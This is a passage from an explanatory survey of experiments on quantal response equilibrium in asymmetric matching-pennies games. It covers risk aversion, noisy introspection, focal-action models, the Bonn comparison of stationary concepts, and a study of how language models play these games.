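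The log-likelihood for the four games rises from −6287.6 to −5926.8, within 16 points of a perfect fit. This is also higher than the noisy Nash model's log-likelihood, which is about −6052 even with a separate γ for each game.

### The missing payoff-scale effect

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber were surprised that quadrupling the prizes made so little difference to play. Goeree and colleagues answer that larger prizes make mistakes rarer by increasing the difference between a good and a bad choice, but that risk aversion partly offsets this because players value the extra money less than proportionally. With r = 0.43, multiplying a prize by 4 multiplies its utility by 4^0.57, or about 2.2.

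They illustrate this with Games B and C, which have nearly the same fitted equilibria and nearly the same observed frequencies. But the risk-neutral model also predicts almost no difference between the two games, so the similarity isn't evidence for risk aversion.

The other two comparisons are more informative. Between Games A and C, where both players' prizes quadruple, Pr(Up) fell by 5 percentage points. The risk-neutral model predicts a fall of 16 points and the risk-averse model predicts 7, so risk aversion explains most of the discrepancy. Between Games A and B, where only Column's prizes quadruple, Pr(Up) fell by just over 1 point. The two models again predict falls of 16 and 7 points, so risk aversion removes a little over half of the predicted fall, but most of the remaining 7 points did not appear in the data.

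The scale effect would disappear completely only at r = 1, where multiplying a prize just adds a constant to its utility. That value would fit the frequencies badly, because Row would hardly care whether the large prize was 40 or 90 cents. Friedman proves more generally that if adding a constant to payoffs doesn't change a regular QRE's predictions, as in the logit form, the model can explain the usual departures from Nash only if its predictions depend on the scale of payoffs. In Friedman's alternative model, players always best-respond, but to beliefs that vary randomly around the opponent's true probabilities. Multiplying the prizes doesn't change which action is best against a given belief, so this model predicts no scale effect, with or without constant relative risk aversion. When Friedman adds risk aversion to both models, they fit Game 4 equally well, and the noisy-belief model fits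 Games A to D better, by about 10 points. The estimates of r are 0.45 for Game 4 under both models, and 0.39 and 0.43 for Games A to D, so they don't depend much on whether the noise is in choices or in beliefs.

### The lottery check

Goeree and colleagues also measured risk aversion without a game. The subjects made ten choices between a safe lottery that paid 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. The subjects were paid for one of the ten choices, picked at random.

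These are the same decisions Row faces in Game 4, with a random device in Column's place. A risk-neutral person would switch to the risky lottery after four safe choices out of ten, once the chance of the higher prize passed 47 per cent, which is also the Nash probability of Left. A person with r = 0.44 would switch after six, once the chance passed 63 per cent.

Subjects chose the safe lottery 54 per cent of the time, and between 52 and 56 per cent in every session. About a third of them made exactly six safe choices, 14 per cent looked risk-loving and 16 per cent looked roughly risk-neutral. Fitting a logit response to all 800 choices gives r = 0.31, with a standard error of 0.03. These choices come from 80 people in seven sessions, whereas the Game 4 data cover 68 people.

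With r = 0.31 and the µ of 0.15 from Game 4, the logit equilibrium has Pr(Up) = 0.48 and Pr(Right) = 0.41. Both are on the same side of one half as the observed 0.47 and 0.35, and not far from them. The risk aversion estimated from the lotteries therefore explains most of the shift towards Left. Explaining all of it requires a somewhat higher r of 0.44, which is less than two standard errors from 0.31.

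The study also cites estimates of 0.52 from laboratory auctions, 0.56 from timber auctions and 0.44 from 37 matrix games that people played once.

### Probability weighting

Players might also avoid the risky action because they distort the probabilities. In prospect theory, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Goeree and colleagues tested this explanation in a model with risk-neutral players and Drazen Prelec's one-parameter weighting function, w(π) = exp(−(−ln π)^δ). The function produces this pattern when δ is below 1 and leaves probabilities unchanged when δ = 1.

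For Ochs's games the weighting model scores −2075.1, only about 3 points worse than risk aversion. But its estimated δ of 1.32 implies that players underweight small chances. A Row player who faces Left 26 per cent of the time would act as if the chance of the large prize were about 22 per cent. Probability weighting was introduced to explain the opposite pattern, in which people overweight small chances, so Goeree, Holt and Palfrey prefer risk aversion.

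### Is r a measure of risk aversion?

In their published abstract, Goeree and colleagues describe the estimates of r as stable across games, but the estimates of µ are not. µ is 3.6 times larger in Game 4 than in Games A to D, even though these games all use the same utility scale. They suggest that payoff scales, subject pools and procedures could be responsible, since some sessions were run by hand and others on computers. Experience could matter too, because Game 4 lasted 10 rounds and the others lasted 50. Ochs's µ is harder to compare because lottery tickets have no obvious value in cents.

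An unstable µ limits how well the model can predict play in a new game. The estimates from Games A to D, r = 0.43 and µ = 0.042, imply Pr(Up) = 0.40 and Pr(Right) = 0.36 in Game 4. The prediction is good for Column but 7 points too low for Row. Prediction in the other direction is worse, since the Game 4 estimates imply that Column plays Left 40 per cent of the time in Game A, when the observed frequency was 24 per cent.

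When each game has its own parameters, r still varies somewhat. The values that reproduce the frequencies exactly are 0.40 in Game A, 0.33 in B, 0.48 in C and 0.45 in D. Beggs rejects the hypothesis that r and λ are both constant across the four games, and finds that λ ranges from 1.15 to 3.91, which is narrower than in the risk-neutral model. A single pair of values for all four games still scores better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

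Beggs also fitted the model to 12 other games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run for 200 rounds each, and found r = 0.16, with a standard error of 0.01. Beggs attributes the low value to the games' design, which exposes players to little risk. But if r measured a stable attitude to risk, it should be hard to estimate from games with little risk, and the standard error should be large.

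Ochs paid players in lottery tickets, which in theory makes them risk-neutral, so his data should give r = 0. The estimate is 0.42, about the same as in the experiments that paid cash. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to remove risk aversion, and cite mixed evidence on the method from other experiments. Another possibility is that r measures something else, which lottery tickets would not remove.

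Beggs offers an explanation between the two. People may be willing to accept a known chance, such as a lottery ticket, but be more cautious about a risk that depends on what another person does. Tickets would then remove only the caution about known chances. This fits Ochs's data but makes the lottery check less relevant, because that check measured attitudes to known chances.

Wooders and Shachat, in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, consider two players who repeatedly play strictly competitive games, in which whatever is better for one is worse for the other. They show that if each player has only two possible outcomes per round, then under a mild condition on preferences, players in any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game play a Nash equilibrium of each round's game, whatever their attitudes to risk. Ordinary matching pennies has two outcomes per player,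 but in the games with X above 1 Row can win X, 1 or nothing, and Game 4 has four different prizes. The theorem doesn't apply to these games, so it doesn't contradict the 2003 study.

The size of the stakes is a more serious difficulty. The model applies r to the prize from a single round and ignores any other money the player has. If a player with r = 0.44 counted even $100 of existing wealth, the rescaled utility of 160 cents would be 0.419, almost the same as the risk-neutral 0.417, so risk aversion would have no visible effect. An r of 0.44 therefore describes people who treat each small prize in isolation. A constant r also implies that multiplying all prizes by the same number leaves lottery choices unchanged. But Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) found that people became much more risk-averse when real payoffs were 20, 50 or 90 times larger, though not when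 the larger payoffs were hypothetical. Goeree and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to losses or large gains.

All these estimates of r come from averages over many people, who clearly differ. When Goeree and colleagues let r vary between people in Game 4, they estimated a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.40, so the standard deviation is larger than the mean. A model that describes individuals well can also fail on averaged data. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested QRE without assuming a logit formula, but they did assume risk-neutral players. They rejected it in the pooled data from a series of matching-pennies games, but couldn't reject it for more than half of the individual subjects. Some of the misfit that r corrects could therefore come from pooling. In Game 4, though, no mixture of risk-neutral QRE players with correct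 beliefs can produce a Pr(Right) below one half.

The logit formula may also affect the estimate. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, estimated both utility and the distribution of errors from matching-pennies choices without assuming a formula for either. When they assumed logit errors, they strongly rejected linear utility. When they let the errors take any shape, linear utility fitted about as well as curved utility, with possible risk aversion only at higher payoffs. Most of the apparent curvature in their experiment therefore came from wrongly assuming logit errors.

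They also found that their subjects chose the action at the top of the screen too often. The payoff table for Game 4 lists the safe actions, Up and Left, first. If subjects saw the game in that form and had a similar habit, their preference for Left would partly reflect its position rather than its safety, and the estimate of r would be too high.

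## Games played once, by people and by language models

Players in a quantal response equilibrium are assumed to know how often their opponents choose each action. People can learn these frequencies over 50 rounds of the same game, but they have to guess them if they play only once. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play matching pennies once and found a far larger own-payoff effect than Ochs or McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had found in repeated play.

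### One prize at three sizes

For each type of game in their paper, Goeree and Holt looked for one version in which people play close to the Nash equilibrium and another, with a changed payoff, in which they do not. Their subjects were undergraduates from economics classes at the University of Virginia, in groups of ten. Each group first played some other game for ten rounds, so the students were used to the laboratory but had no experience of the game itself. Fifty students played matching pennies, 25 in each role, for these prizes in cents:

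| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | Z, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Down** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Z was 80, 320 or 44 cents. Subtracting 40 cents from every prize and then dividing by 40 cents gives the game from the first section, with X equal to 1, 7 and 0.1 respectively.

Up pays Row Zq + 40(1 − q) on average and Down pays 40q + 80(1 − q), so Up's advantage is Zq − 40 cents. It is zero at q = 40/Z, which is 1/2, 1/8 and 10/11 in the three games. Right's advantage for Column is 80p − 40 cents, which does not depend on Z and is zero at p = 1/2.

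| Z | Nash Pr(Up) | Observed Pr(Up) | Nash Pr(Left) | Observed Pr(Left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 320 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 44 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.909 | 0.80 |

Changing one of Row's prizes raised the share of Row players who chose Up from 8 to 96 per cent, although Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Goeree and Holt conclude that the Nash prediction works in the symmetric game only by coincidence.

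Column players came much closer to their Nash probabilities, even though they were not indifferent between Left and Right. When Z was 320, nearly every Row player chose Up, which made Right worth 37 cents more than Left to Column players. 84 per cent of them chose Right, and they seem to have done so because they guessed what Row would do.

Goeree and Holt mention another experiment in which people played these three games for ten rounds each. Row's choices again followed Row's own prizes, but less strongly than when people played each game once.

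### One λ cannot fit both roles

The direction of these results agrees with the logit equilibrium. When X is 7, the model requires p above 1/2 and q between 1/8 and 1/2, and when X is 0.1 it requires p below 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 10/11. All four observed frequencies are inside these bounds. The sizes are harder to explain. Dividing the log-odds of each role's choices by its average payoff advantage, as for Games A to D, gives these precisions, measured per dime:

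| Z | Row's better action | Row's implied λ | Column's better action | Column's implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | Up, by 11.2¢ | 2.8 | Right, by 36.8¢ | 0.45 |
| 44 | Down, by 4.8¢ | 5.1 | Left, by 33.6¢ | 0.41 |

Column's λ is almost the same in the two games, as the model requires, but Row's λ is 6 times Column's in one game and 12 times in the other. In Games A to D, Row players were instead less precise than Column players, by a factor of 3 to 23. Giving each role its own λ would not help much, because Row is more precise than Column in one-shot play but less precise in repeated play.

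With money payoffs and a common λ, the equilibrium p is at most 0.847 in the 320 game and at least 0.346 in the 44 game, whatever the value of λ. The observed values, 0.96 and 0.08, both fall outside these limits. If each Row player in the 320 game chose Up with probability 0.847, the chance of 24 or more Ups among 25 players would be about 9 per cent, so that game alone is weak evidence against the model. In the 44 game, with a probability of 0.346, the chance of two or fewer Ups among 25 players is only about 0.2 per cent. The 44 game is therefore stronger evidence against the model, although it gets less attention.

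### Why risk aversion does not help

In the 2003 study by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, a risk-aversion coefficient of r = 0.44 repaired the fit. In the one-shot games it makes the fit worse. At r = 0.44, a prize of x cents has utility x^0.56, which gives 25.3 for 320 cents, 11.6 for 80 cents and 7.9 for 40 cents. If Column plays Left 16 per cent of the time, Row's expected utilities in the 320 game are

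Up: 0.16 × 25.3 + 0.84 × 7.9 = 10.7,

Down: 0.16 × 7.9 + 0.84 × 11.6 = 11.0.

Down is slightly better, so a noisy Row with correct beliefs would choose Up a little less than half the time, but 96 per cent chose Up.

The 16 per cent figure for Left comes from only 4 of 25 Column players, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 36 per cent. A Row player with r = 0.44 is indifferent between Up and Down when the probability of Left is 17.7 per cent, so one more Column player choosing Left would have made Up the better action. Row's implied λ of 2.8 is also sensitive to a single Column player's choice. With five Lefts it would be 1.3, and with three it would be negative, because Up would then pay less than Down on average. The calculation shows that risk aversion doesn't explain why Row chose Up so often, but it cannot show that Up was a mistake.

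The 44 game allows a firmer conclusion, because no attitude to risk can make its frequencies consistent with a single λ. If the utility of 40 cents is 0 and that of 80 cents is 1, the utility of 44 cents, v, is between 0 and 1. At the observed frequencies, Down's advantage for Row is 0.2 − 0.8v, which is at most 0.2, and Left's advantage for Column is 1 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.84. Column players therefore had at least four times as much to gain from their better action, but only 80 per cent of them chose it, compared with 92 per cent of Row players.

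### Noisy introspection

If the assumption of correct beliefs is the problem, a model of one-shot play can drop it, as *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (Goeree and Holt, 2004) does. In that model, Row makes a logit response to a guess about what Column will do. That guess is a noisier logit response to a guess about what Column expects Row to do, and so on. The noise grows with each step because it is harder to reason about what others think you think than about what you want. After enough steps, the noise is so large that the guess gives both actions effectively equal probability, whatever the payoffs.

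For example, suppose that Row's own choice has a noise parameter of µ = 24 cents and that µ doubles with each further step. In the 320 game the chain for Row, starting from the deep end, is:

| Step | µ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What Row thinks Column thinks Row thinks Column expects of Row | 384¢ | Up 58% |
| What Row thinks Column thinks Row expects of Column | 192¢ | Left 49% |
| What Row thinks Column expects of Row | 96¢ | Up 77% |
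| What Row expects of Column | 48¢ | Left 39% |
| What Row does | 24¢ | Up 97% |

The same calculation for Column gives Left 20 per cent of the time. The results for Row and Column are close to the observed 96 and 16 per cent. Row expected Column to play Left 39 per cent of the time, which is too high. Equilibrium rules out such mistaken beliefs, but nothing in a one-shot game prevents them.

If the noise µ stayed the same at every step, the chain of responses would be repeated substitution, which doesn't converge in asymmetric matching pennies when µ is small. The model avoids this problem by raising µ at each step, so that choices at the deep steps hardly respond to payoffs. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* proves that the chain then converges. The paper also estimates the model on 37 matrix games that people played once and compares its accuracy with that of Nash equilibrium and the logit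 equilibrium.

The model again fits the 44 game poorly. With the same noise values, it predicts Up 33 per cent of the time and Left 58 per cent, but players chose them 8 and 80 per cent of the time. Starting at µ = 8 cents and quadrupling it at each step gives 11 and 80 per cent, but the same values predict Left 1 per cent of the time in the 320 game. The 44 game is difficult to fit because Row has little to gain in it. If Row expects Left half the time, Down is better by only 18 cents, whereas in the 320 game Up is better by 120 cents. Yet Row players were almost as unanimous in the 44 game as in the 320 game.

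Later evidence from the 11–20 game supports the model. In this game, each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game* (2018) fitted four models of strategic thinking to one version of the game and used them to predict behaviour and beliefs in five others. The models in which players expect others to be noisy, including noisy introspection, predicted best.

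### Focal actions

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, keep the assumption of correct beliefs and change the payoffs instead. In their focal logit equilibrium, a player may find some actions focal, meaning they stand out for reasons other than expected payoff. A focal action gets a bonus δ, and the odds of choosing it over a non-focal one become exp(λ(π₁ − π₂ + δ)). The model drops the monotonicity axiom of regular QRE, because a player can choose a focal action more often than one with a higher expected payoff.

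They propose a regret-based rule for which actions are focal. An action's maximum regret is the most that a player who chose it could have gained by choosing differently. An action is focal if its maximum regret is no higher than the average over the player's actions. In the 320 game, Up's maximum regret is 40 cents, when Column plays Right, and Down's is 280 cents, when Column plays Left, so Up is focal. In the 44 game, Up's is 40 cents and Down's is 4, so Down is focal. Column's two actions always have the same maximum regret, so neither gets an advantage, and the same is true of Row's actions in the symmetric game.

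The table compares this model's fit with that of three others, using 25 choices per role in each of the two asymmetric games. The AIC is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. Kovach and Tserenjigmid report the figures for plain and focal logit.

| Model | Z = 320: Pr(Up), Pr(Left) | Z = 44: Pr(Up), Pr(Left) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.96, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.80 | |
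| Nash | 0.50, 0.125 | 0.50, 0.909 | 119.4 |
| Logit, one λ | 0.788, 0.190 | 0.348, 0.682 | 89.34 |
| Logit, one λ for each role | 0.98, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.78 | 74.4 |
| Focal logit, one λ and one δ | 0.954, 0.177 | 0.075, 0.808 | 73.43 |

The focal model's λ is 0.42 per dime, the value that Column's choices imply, and its δ, the bonus for the focal action, is 55 cents. At the predicted frequencies in the 320 game, Up earns Row 17 cents more than Down, and the bonus raises this to 72 cents. Multiplying by λ gives log-odds of about 3, or a 95 per cent chance of Up. The bonus is larger than the 40 cents Column has at stake in guessing right, so most of Row's behaviour in this model comes from the attraction of the focal action.

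The focal model's near-perfect fit does not show that focality is the cause, because plain logit with a separate λ for each role has the same number of parameters and fits almost as well. The focal model's δ barely changes when it is estimated separately for each game (60 and 51 cents), which favours that model.

The model has difficulty with repeated play, though. In Game A, the regret rule makes Up focal, because Up's maximum regret is 10 cents and Down's is 90. But Row players there chose Up less often than Column's λ would imply, so the model would need a negative bonus to fit their choices. Up may become less attractive with experience, but then the model needs an account of how focal actions change over a session.

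### The same prizes in Beijing

In *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, Leng, Lian and colleagues (2023) ran Goeree and Holt's two asymmetric games at Tsinghua University, with the prizes converted to yuan. Their 164 subjects played each game for 50 rounds and could see their own past results, so the study replicates the payoffs but not the one-shot design.

In the sessions with random matching, Row players chose Up 53 per cent of the time in the 320 game, which was not significantly different from the Nash probability of one half. They chose it 40 per cent of the time in the 44 game. Leng and colleagues conclude that Row players with the large prize showed essentially no own-payoff effect. They suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's perspective, which a player needs to do to find the mixed equilibrium.

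Other features of the data make this reading doubtful. Up was still 13 percentage points more common in the game where it had the larger prize, which is the direction the logit equilibrium predicts. Row players chose Up about half the time, which is close to the Nash probability but was a poor response to the Column players, who chose Left 27 per cent of the time. Against that play, Up in the 320 game paid 65 per cent more than Down on average, so a Row player who had worked out what the opponents were doing would have chosen Up more often.

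The first round is the closest comparison to one-shot play. Among Row players who had seen neither game before, 23 of 41 chose Up in the 320 game and 13 of 41 in the 44 game. The gap is 24 percentage points, compared with the 88 that Goeree and Holt found. These players knew that 49 more rounds would follow, which may have encouraged them to vary their choices. They also knew more game theory than most subjects. All said they had heard of it, and about a third had taken a course in it.

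Leng and colleagues also fitted a QRE in which players dislike each other's winnings, so that each player's payoff falls by α for every unit the opponent earns. A spiteful Column avoids Left because it could give Row the 320 prize, so Row does not need to play Up as often to keep Column away from Left. Fitting the 320 game takes α = 1.2, and fitting the 44 game takes α = 0.2. A value of 1.2 means that players would give up a yuan to take a yuan from a stranger, and it is hard to see why the same people should be only one-sixth as spiteful in the other game. To fit Goeree and Holt's data, players must instead be altruistic.

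Newer one-shot data from elsewhere show Nash equilibrium failing where Goeree and Holt found it failed. Külpmann and Kuzmics (2022), in *Comparing theories of one-shot play out of treatment*, calibrated several theories on older experiments and used them to predict new ones. Nash equilibrium with risk aversion was among the best predictors in four of six groups of choices. One of the two exceptions was the choices of the player in asymmetric matching pennies whose own prizes are unequal.

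### Language models

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the same kind of game on six language models, namely Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Row's top-left prize was 2, 4 or 8 times a base prize. The games with multiples of 2 and 8 have the same payoff ratios as Goeree and Holt's games with 80 and 320 cents. Each reply came from a fresh conversation, the prompt did not mention equilibrium or randomizing, and no money was paid.

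When the models reasoned before answering, they played much like the Virginia students. As Row, they chose Up in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies when the prize was largest, compared with about half in the symmetric game. As Column, most of them chose Left less often when Row's prize first doubled, but hardly changed when it doubled again.

The resemblance is only in the averages. Foster sent each version of the prompt to a model many times, which no one can do with a person in a one-shot game. Gemma 4 answered Up in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 versions with the two larger prizes. In all 1,440 replies for the symmetric game, it picked the action the prompt listed first, so it chose each action half the time there because Foster listed each one first equally often. In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always calculated the equilibrium probabilities but then argued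 for a single action.

A researcher could fit a λ to such data, but it would not measure how errors depend on their cost. Raising the base prize tenfold moved no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. Because choices changed so little and λ is measured in units of one over payoff, the fitted value would have to fall about a hundredfold as the base prize rose from $10 to $1,000. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) study other games and similarly treat a fitted λ as a summary that depends on the payoffs and the model, not as a measure of rationality.

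Foster also let the models request random numbers between 0 and 1. In a separate task, the models had to choose an action with a stated probability. Without random numbers, they nearly always picked the more likely action, so their average error was 16 to 19 percentage points. With random numbers, the error fell to 1 to 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

The tool helped only the models that used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it to draw a number in nearly every decision, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 85 per cent of decisions with the larger prizes. The own-payoff effect almost vanished for both. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 per cent of its decisions in the symmetric game but in only 7 per cent when the prizes were unequal, and its own-payoff effect was as large as before. An opponent who knew the choice frequencies of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Nemotron could still have earned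 about 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff.

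## Comparisons with rival models across many games

Most of the estimates so far come from small sets of similar games, and researchers often fitted a new λ to each. A harder test is to fit one λ to many different games and compare the fit with that of other theories on the same data. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura 2008) reports such a test, run at the University of Bonn. Selten and Chmura ranked the logit equilibrium fourth out of five theories, but most of the gap between it and the top theories came from a wrong value of λ.

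### The Bonn experiment

The subjects were 864 students in 108 groups of eight, each with four Row players and four Column players. Each group played a single game for 200 rounds with random matching, and after each round players saw their opponent's choice and earnings. No student played a second game and the groups never mixed, so there were 108 independent observations.

There were twelve games, each with one mixed Nash equilibrium. In Games 1 to 6 the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Games 7 to 12 are copies of these, with a constant added to Row's payoffs when Column plays Right and to Column's payoffs when Row plays Up. Such a constant changes neither the Nash nor the logit equilibrium. This is Game 1, in points worth 1.6 euro cents each:

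| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

If p is the probability of Up and q the probability of Left, Up's expected payoff exceeds Down's by 11q − 10, and Right's exceeds Left's by 11p − 1. In the Nash equilibrium, players therefore choose Up 9.1 per cent of the time and Left 90.9 per cent. The players actually chose Up 7.9 per cent of the time and Left 69 per cent.

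Selten and Chmura scored each prediction by its squared distance from the observed frequencies of Up and Left. Against the average frequencies in Game 1, the Nash equilibrium scores (0.091 − 0.079)² + (0.909 − 0.690)² = 0.048. They calculated this distance for each group, averaged it within each game and then averaged the twelve games with equal weight. Variation between groups playing the same game adds about 0.006 to every theory's score.

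### The rival concepts

Selten and Chmura tested three concepts besides the Nash and logit equilibria. In each, as in the logit equilibrium, Row's curve rises and Column's falls in all twelve games, so each concept makes a single prediction per game.

In an **action-sampling equilibrium**, each player remembers a few of the opponent's past choices and plays the best response to that sample. Selten and Chmura chose a sample of seven because of a well-known psychology paper on short-term memory. In Game 1, Up is better only if Left makes up more than 10/11 of the sample, so Row plays Up only if all seven choices are Left. Column plays Left only if all seven are Down. So p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷, which gives p = 0.057 and q = 0.664.

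In a **payoff-sampling equilibrium**, a player recalls several past payoffs from each of their two actions and chooses the action with the larger total. The model fitted best with six payoffs per action.

**Impulse balance equilibrium** assumes that a player who sees afterwards that the other action would have earned more feels an impulse towards it, equal to the missed payoff. In equilibrium, each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal. Losses, meaning any shortfall from the payoff the player could have guaranteed with one action, count twice.

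In Game 1, Row can guarantee 9 by playing Down. At (Up, Right) Row gets 0 instead of 10, which is a missed payoff of 10 and a loss of 9, so the impulse towards Down is 19. At (Down, Left) Row misses 1 point, so the impulse towards Up is 1. Column can guarantee 8 and never gets less, so Column has no losses, only an impulse of 10 towards Right at (Up, Left) and of 1 towards Left at (Down, Right). The two balance conditions are

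19p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q,

10pq = (1 − p)(1 − q).

Under the first condition, the odds of Up equal the odds of Left divided by 19. Under the second, the product of the two odds is 1/10. The odds of Left are therefore √1.9, or about 1.38, so q = 0.580 and p = 0.068.

The same steps give a simple formula for the game in the first section, where each player can guarantee only 0 and there are no losses:

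p = √X/(1 + √X) and q = 1/(1 + √X).

Row's own prize therefore raises p, as in the logit equilibrium, but the formula has no parameter to fit. At X = 9 it gives p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, and at X = 4 it gives 0.67 and 0.33. In Games A to D, Column's choices were within one percentage point of these values, while Row chose Up 11 to 16 points less often than predicted. The log-likelihood for the four games is about −6092, much better than the −6287.6 of the risk-neutral logit equilibrium with one fitted λ.

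### The ranking and its correction

Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, the logit equilibrium and Nash. The top three differed little, and the difference between the first two was not significant. They reported a best-fitting λ of 8.84 per point. At that value the logit equilibrium is close to Nash, and in Game 1 the logit equilibrium is p = 0.070 and q = 0.882.

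Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data, corrected several errors and concluded that Nash fits worst and the other four concepts fit about equally well. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, gives the corrected best-fitting parameters as λ = 1.05 and, for action sampling, a sample of 12 choices, not 7. The published logit probabilities for Games 1 and 2 are correct for λ = 8.84, so the mistake was in the search for the best λ, not in solving for the equilibrium.

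The correction matters a lot for the logit equilibrium. The last column of the table gives scores recalculated from the average frequencies in each game, with λ = 1 and a sample size of 12.

| Concept | Score in 2008 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 0.0096 | 0.0095 |
| Payoff sampling | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Action sampling | 0.0118 | 0.0095 |
| Logit equilibrium | 0.0276 | 0.0109 |
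| Nash equilibrium | 0.0320 | 0.0318 |

The logit equilibrium's score improves, falling by 60 per cent. In Game 1, λ = 1.05 gives p = 0.042 and q = 0.638, and this q is much closer to Column's observed 0.690 than the earlier 0.882. Action sampling also improves, but its new sample size weakens the short-term memory argument for the original sample size of seven.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*. Both sides now agree that Nash predicts worst and that impulse balance has no parameter to estimate. But Selten and colleagues thought it an exaggeration to say that the data cannot distinguish between the other four models. In their new tests, the logit equilibrium never did significantly better than any of its three rivals. Payoff sampling beat it over all twelve games, as did action sampling, though only at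 the 10 per cent level. Impulse balance beat it only in Games 7 to 12.

The two sides also disagree about whether having no parameter is an advantage. Brunner and colleagues consider it attractive in theory but less suitable for empirical work. Selten and colleagues answer that a model without parameters gives its prediction before the data arrive. Across the datasets that Brunner and colleagues analysed, the best-fitting λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, and the best-fitting sample size in the action-sampling model ranged from 1 to 12. Differences in λ can partly reflect payoff units, but sample size has no units, so the logit model is not the only one with unstable estimates.

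### Games that should look the same

The logit equilibrium predicts identical play in both games of each pair whatever the value of λ, and Nash equilibrium and action sampling also predict identical play. This prediction fails in some pairs, which an average score does not show. Row players chose Up 8 per cent of the time in Game 1 and 14 per cent in Game 7, which is paired with it, while Column players chose Left 69 per cent of the time in Game 1 and 56 per cent in Game 7. Beggs tested all six pairs and rejected identical play in four.

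With the added constant, Row helps Column by playing Up, and Column helps Row by playing Right. Up was more common with the constant than without it in five of the six pairs of games, which suggests some attempt to cooperate, but Right was more common in only three. In an earlier pilot with a similar game, many subjects reported trying to cooperate.

Impulse balance and payoff sampling can predict different play in paired games, but neither correctly predicts how play in Game 7 differs from play in Game 1. Impulse balance correctly predicts more Up, but it also predicts more Left, when Left became less common. Payoff sampling gets the direction of both changes wrong. In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) later ran five versions of an asymmetric matching-pennies game with the same Nash and logit predictions, and play again differed substantially between them.

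### Loss aversion and risk aversion

Brunner and colleagues argue that impulse balance owes much of its success to the double counting of losses. Their main example is Game 4 of the 2003 study, where the safe actions pay 160 or 200 cents and the risky ones 10 or 370. Each player can guarantee 160, so the only loss is the fall from 160 to 10, a missed payoff of 150 and a loss of 150. The impulse towards the safe action is therefore 300, and the impulse towards the risky one is 370 − 200 = 170. Balancing these gives p = 0.50 and

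q = 300/(300 + 170) = 0.64,

close to the observed 0.47 and 0.65. If losses counted only once, the impulse of 300 would be 150 and q would be 0.47, on the wrong side of one half. In this game, double counting explains why Column preferred Left.

Selten and Chmura apply the double counting by halving the part of each payoff above the guaranteed payoff, so 370 becomes 265 and 200 becomes 180. Any other theory can then use the changed payoffs. On the utility scale of the 2003 study, this makes 160 and 200 cents worth 0.588 and 0.667, close to the 0.568 and 0.664 that r = 0.44 gave. Loss aversion and risk aversion therefore change the payoffs in Game 4 in almost the same way, so choices in that game cannot distinguish between them.

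With the changed payoffs and a noise level of µ = 40 cents, the logit equilibrium gives p = 0.47 and q = 0.66. Brunner and colleagues found that, with loss aversion added, the logit equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit this game slightly better than impulse balance. Selten and colleagues accept this for Game 4 but reject loss aversion as a general explanation, because adding it to the sampling concepts significantly worsened their fit to the Bonn data. Adding it to the logit equilibrium made no significant difference overall, improving the fit in Games 7 to 12 and worsening it in Games 1 to 6.

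Games A to D also separate the effects of loss aversion and risk aversion. The guaranteed payoff in these games is zero, so there are no losses, and the changed payoffs are half the original ones. Halving the payoffs only rescales λ, so loss aversion cannot improve the logit fit, although risk aversion did. Impulse balance does well in these games because its balance conditions have √X where the Nash equilibrium has X, not because of loss aversion.

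### What a ranking can establish

The Bonn comparison measures how closely each theory predicts average play in these games when it has at most one parameter, which must take the same value in every game. This restriction is useful because, as Selten and Chmura point out, fitting a new λ to each game would use one parameter to predict only two frequencies. They deliberately included few games with equilibria near 50–50, where all the theories make similar predictions. They also developed impulse balance and action sampling on two pilot games, which they left out of the comparison.

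The choice of score can change the order. Noti used the same theories in reverse, hiding one payoff of a Bonn game and estimating it from how people played. These are the errors in points:

| Concept | Root mean squared error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 |
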